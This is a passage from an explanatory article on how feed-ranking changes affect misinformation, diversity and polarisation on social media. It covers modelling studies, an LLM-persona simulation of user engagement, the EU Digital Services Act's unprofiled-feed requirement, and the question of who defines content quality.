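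None of these measures shows whether people end up with more accurate beliefs. Jason Burton and colleagues studied this directly in a controlled online experiment with American participants. According to the University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized beliefs*, their results suggest that simple changes to how content is selected can make beliefs more accurate and less polarised. The researchers think platforms may avoid such changes if they threaten revenue, and suggest that regulation may be necessary.

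### Predicting the effects of a change

Field experiments are expensive, and they miss effects that appear only when everyone's feed changes. Pisani and colleagues therefore built a model that separates what users see from how they respond. For one user and one prominent account, the expected number of retweets in a month is

ν × q × p

where ν is the number of posts the user sees, q is the fraction of them that come from the account, and p is the chance that the user retweets a post from it. A new ranking changes q, while an accuracy prompt changes p.

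The fraction q depends on what similar users retweeted and on how often the account posts, with the number of posts A raised to the power γ. If one account posts four times as often as another and everything else is equal, users see it 4^γ times as much, or about three times as much at γ = 0.8. Halving γ to 0.4 lowers this to about 1.7 times, which reduces the advantage of frequent posting without capping how much anyone posts.

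The researchers fitted the model to retweets of Italian politicians and news outlets from 2018 to 2022, then simulated four changes for all users. Diversity is the effective fraction of accounts across which a user spreads their retweets. Segregation measures how little the audiences of different groups of accounts overlap.

| Change | Retweets per user per month | Diversity | Segregation |
|---|---|---|---|
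| Prebunking videos | −1.6 | −0.001 | −0.001 |
| Accuracy prompts | −0.3 | −0.0002 | Negligible |
| Chronological feed | −1.5 | +0.012 | −0.11 |
| Weaker effects of posting frequency and user similarity | +3.8 | +0.001 | −0.01 |

Each month's data covers 75 to 90 accounts, so a gain of 0.012 in diversity means that a user effectively spreads retweets over about one more account. Pisani and colleagues conclude that changing what users see affects the structure of the debate more than changing how they respond. The table does not show that it is also a better remedy for misinformation, because it contains no measure of quality. The prompts and videos applied only to untrustworthy sources, and the retweets they reduced are the ones they are meant to prevent.

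The last row is the model's most interesting prediction because engagement rises while the other two measures improve slightly. But the researchers chose the settings by exploring the model, and only a test on real users can show whether people would respond the same way. In the model, users never start retweeting an account they did not retweet the month before, prominent accounts do not change how much they post, and one user's response has no effect on another's. The data also cover only people who retweeted every month, who are probably unlike most users.

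#### Simulated users

*Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (Li, Wertz and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of drawing attention to posts from reliable news outlets, using a language model in place of users. The study gave GPT-4o-mini 13,835 personas, each with an age, gender and level of education, and showed each persona 20 feeds of 40 real tweets.

| Feed | News as a share of all engagement |
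|---|---|
| Unchanged | 1.1% |
| Two news posts added in random places | 7.6% |
| Four news posts added in random places | 12.0% |
| Two news posts added under celebrities' names | 15.0% |
| Two news posts added near the top | 40.8% |

Li, Wertz and colleagues compared their simulated results for randomly placed posts with an experiment that gave people more news recommendations on YouTube. In the experiment, each extra percentage point of news in the recommendations raised news viewing by 1.36 points. The simulated figures were close, at 1.33 for two posts and 1.11 for four, although the simulation measured likes, comments, reposts and follows rather than viewing.

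There was no comparable human experiment for posts near the top. The same calculation gives about 8 points of engagement for each point of added news, six times the YouTube figure. The effect is probably this large because of how language models process text. In the unchanged feeds, 70% of engagement went to the first three posts, and the top post got the same amount whether or not it was news. People also favour the top of a feed, but they scroll through it, while the language model received all 40 posts as one block of text. The researchers warn against trusting the size of this effect. The simulation is useful for choosing what to test next, and the main recommendation from it, to move credible news up instead of adding more, would be easy to test on people.

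### Europe's right to an unprofiled feed

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms (those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU) to offer at least one feed that does not rely on profiling. Profiling means using personal data to predict a person's interests or behaviour. The Act also requires these platforms to assess and reduce risks to public debate, including those from their recommender systems. In separate guidelines, the European Commission asks platforms to consider making an unprofiled feed the default for children.

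Chronological feeds usually seem to be less hostile than engagement-ranked ones, as the studies of X, Facebook and Bluesky all found. Their content does not seem to be more reliable, however. On Facebook, untrustworthy sources made up a larger share of the chronological feed than of the ranked feed, which penalised them. A platform could still apply such penalties under a rule against profiling, because it can rank an unreliable source lower for everyone without knowing anything about individual readers.

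A feed without profiling does not have to be chronological either. A platform could show everyone the same list of popular posts, but in the TikTok-like simulation by Saeed and colleagues, early luck largely determined the quality of such a list. The European rule's effect on quality therefore depends on which alternative each platform builds.

The effect of an alternative feed also depends on how many people use it. In the experiment on X by Gauthier and colleagues, only 24% of participants had been using the chronological feed beforehand. Pisani and colleagues found that segregation fell in 86% of their simulations even when only 10% of users switched. But they chose those users at random, whereas people who look for an alternative feed in the settings may already read more widely than others.

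Pisani and colleagues write that authorities have been slow to enforce the Act's data-access provisions, while platforms have restricted the tools researchers once used. Without such data, outsiders can confirm that a platform offers an unprofiled feed but will struggle to tell whether people who use it see more or less misinformation.

### Who decides what quality is?

Someone has to define quality before a feed can be ranked to favour it. A feed that demotes outrage may also demote an accurate report of an atrocity, because readers and writers are rightly angry about it. Opposition to cooperation between parties, one of the attitudes that Piccardi and colleagues' classifier detected, can be a legitimate political position. A government or company that controlled the definition could use it against critics.

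Researchers have tried moving hostile posts down the feed instead of removing them. "We didn't remove anything," Piccardi's co-author Chenyan Jia told Northeastern Global News in *New research reveals algorithms’ hidden political power*, citing concerns about censorship. Yet participants in the reduced-hostility group saw 91% fewer hostile posts than the control group, so for most readers, moving a post down differed little from removing it.

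The Bluesky ranking lowered prolific accounts, and it made toxic posts less likely to appear and constructive ones more likely. In Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling*, Brady described it as reducing the influence of extreme users and said that "we're not making any kind of top-down decision about content itself". That description fits the lowering of prolific accounts, but somebody had to decide which posts were toxic and which were constructive.

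A stronger reply is that platforms already make such decisions. When X gave one reply as much weight as 27 likes, it chose which posts would succeed without considering whether they were true. The same applies to Li and Gao's threshold for replies and quotes, and to any choice of how much weight to give popularity. Even a chronological feed favours whoever posts most. Since no order is neutral, platforms should have to justify the one they use by comparing its effects on users with those of the alternatives.

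This reply justifies considering other rankings, but it does not give any one institution the right to choose among them. Users could make some of the decisions themselves. *The Ranking Effect* (2025) describes a tool by Kolluri and colleagues that lets people reorder their feeds by 78 values, including wisdom and usefulness. However, people may use this control to avoid their opponents. Ranking by stated preference reduced anger on Twitter but may have reinforced echo chambers. Relying on approval from both parties gives more people a say in the decision, but both parties can approve of something false.

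Platforms could also make their ranking mistakes visible. They could publish their rules for demoting posts, let authors appeal, and have fact-checkers and reviewers from different political groups check a random sample of demoted posts. If most of the sample turned out to be accurate, both critics and defenders of the ranking could see that it was failing.
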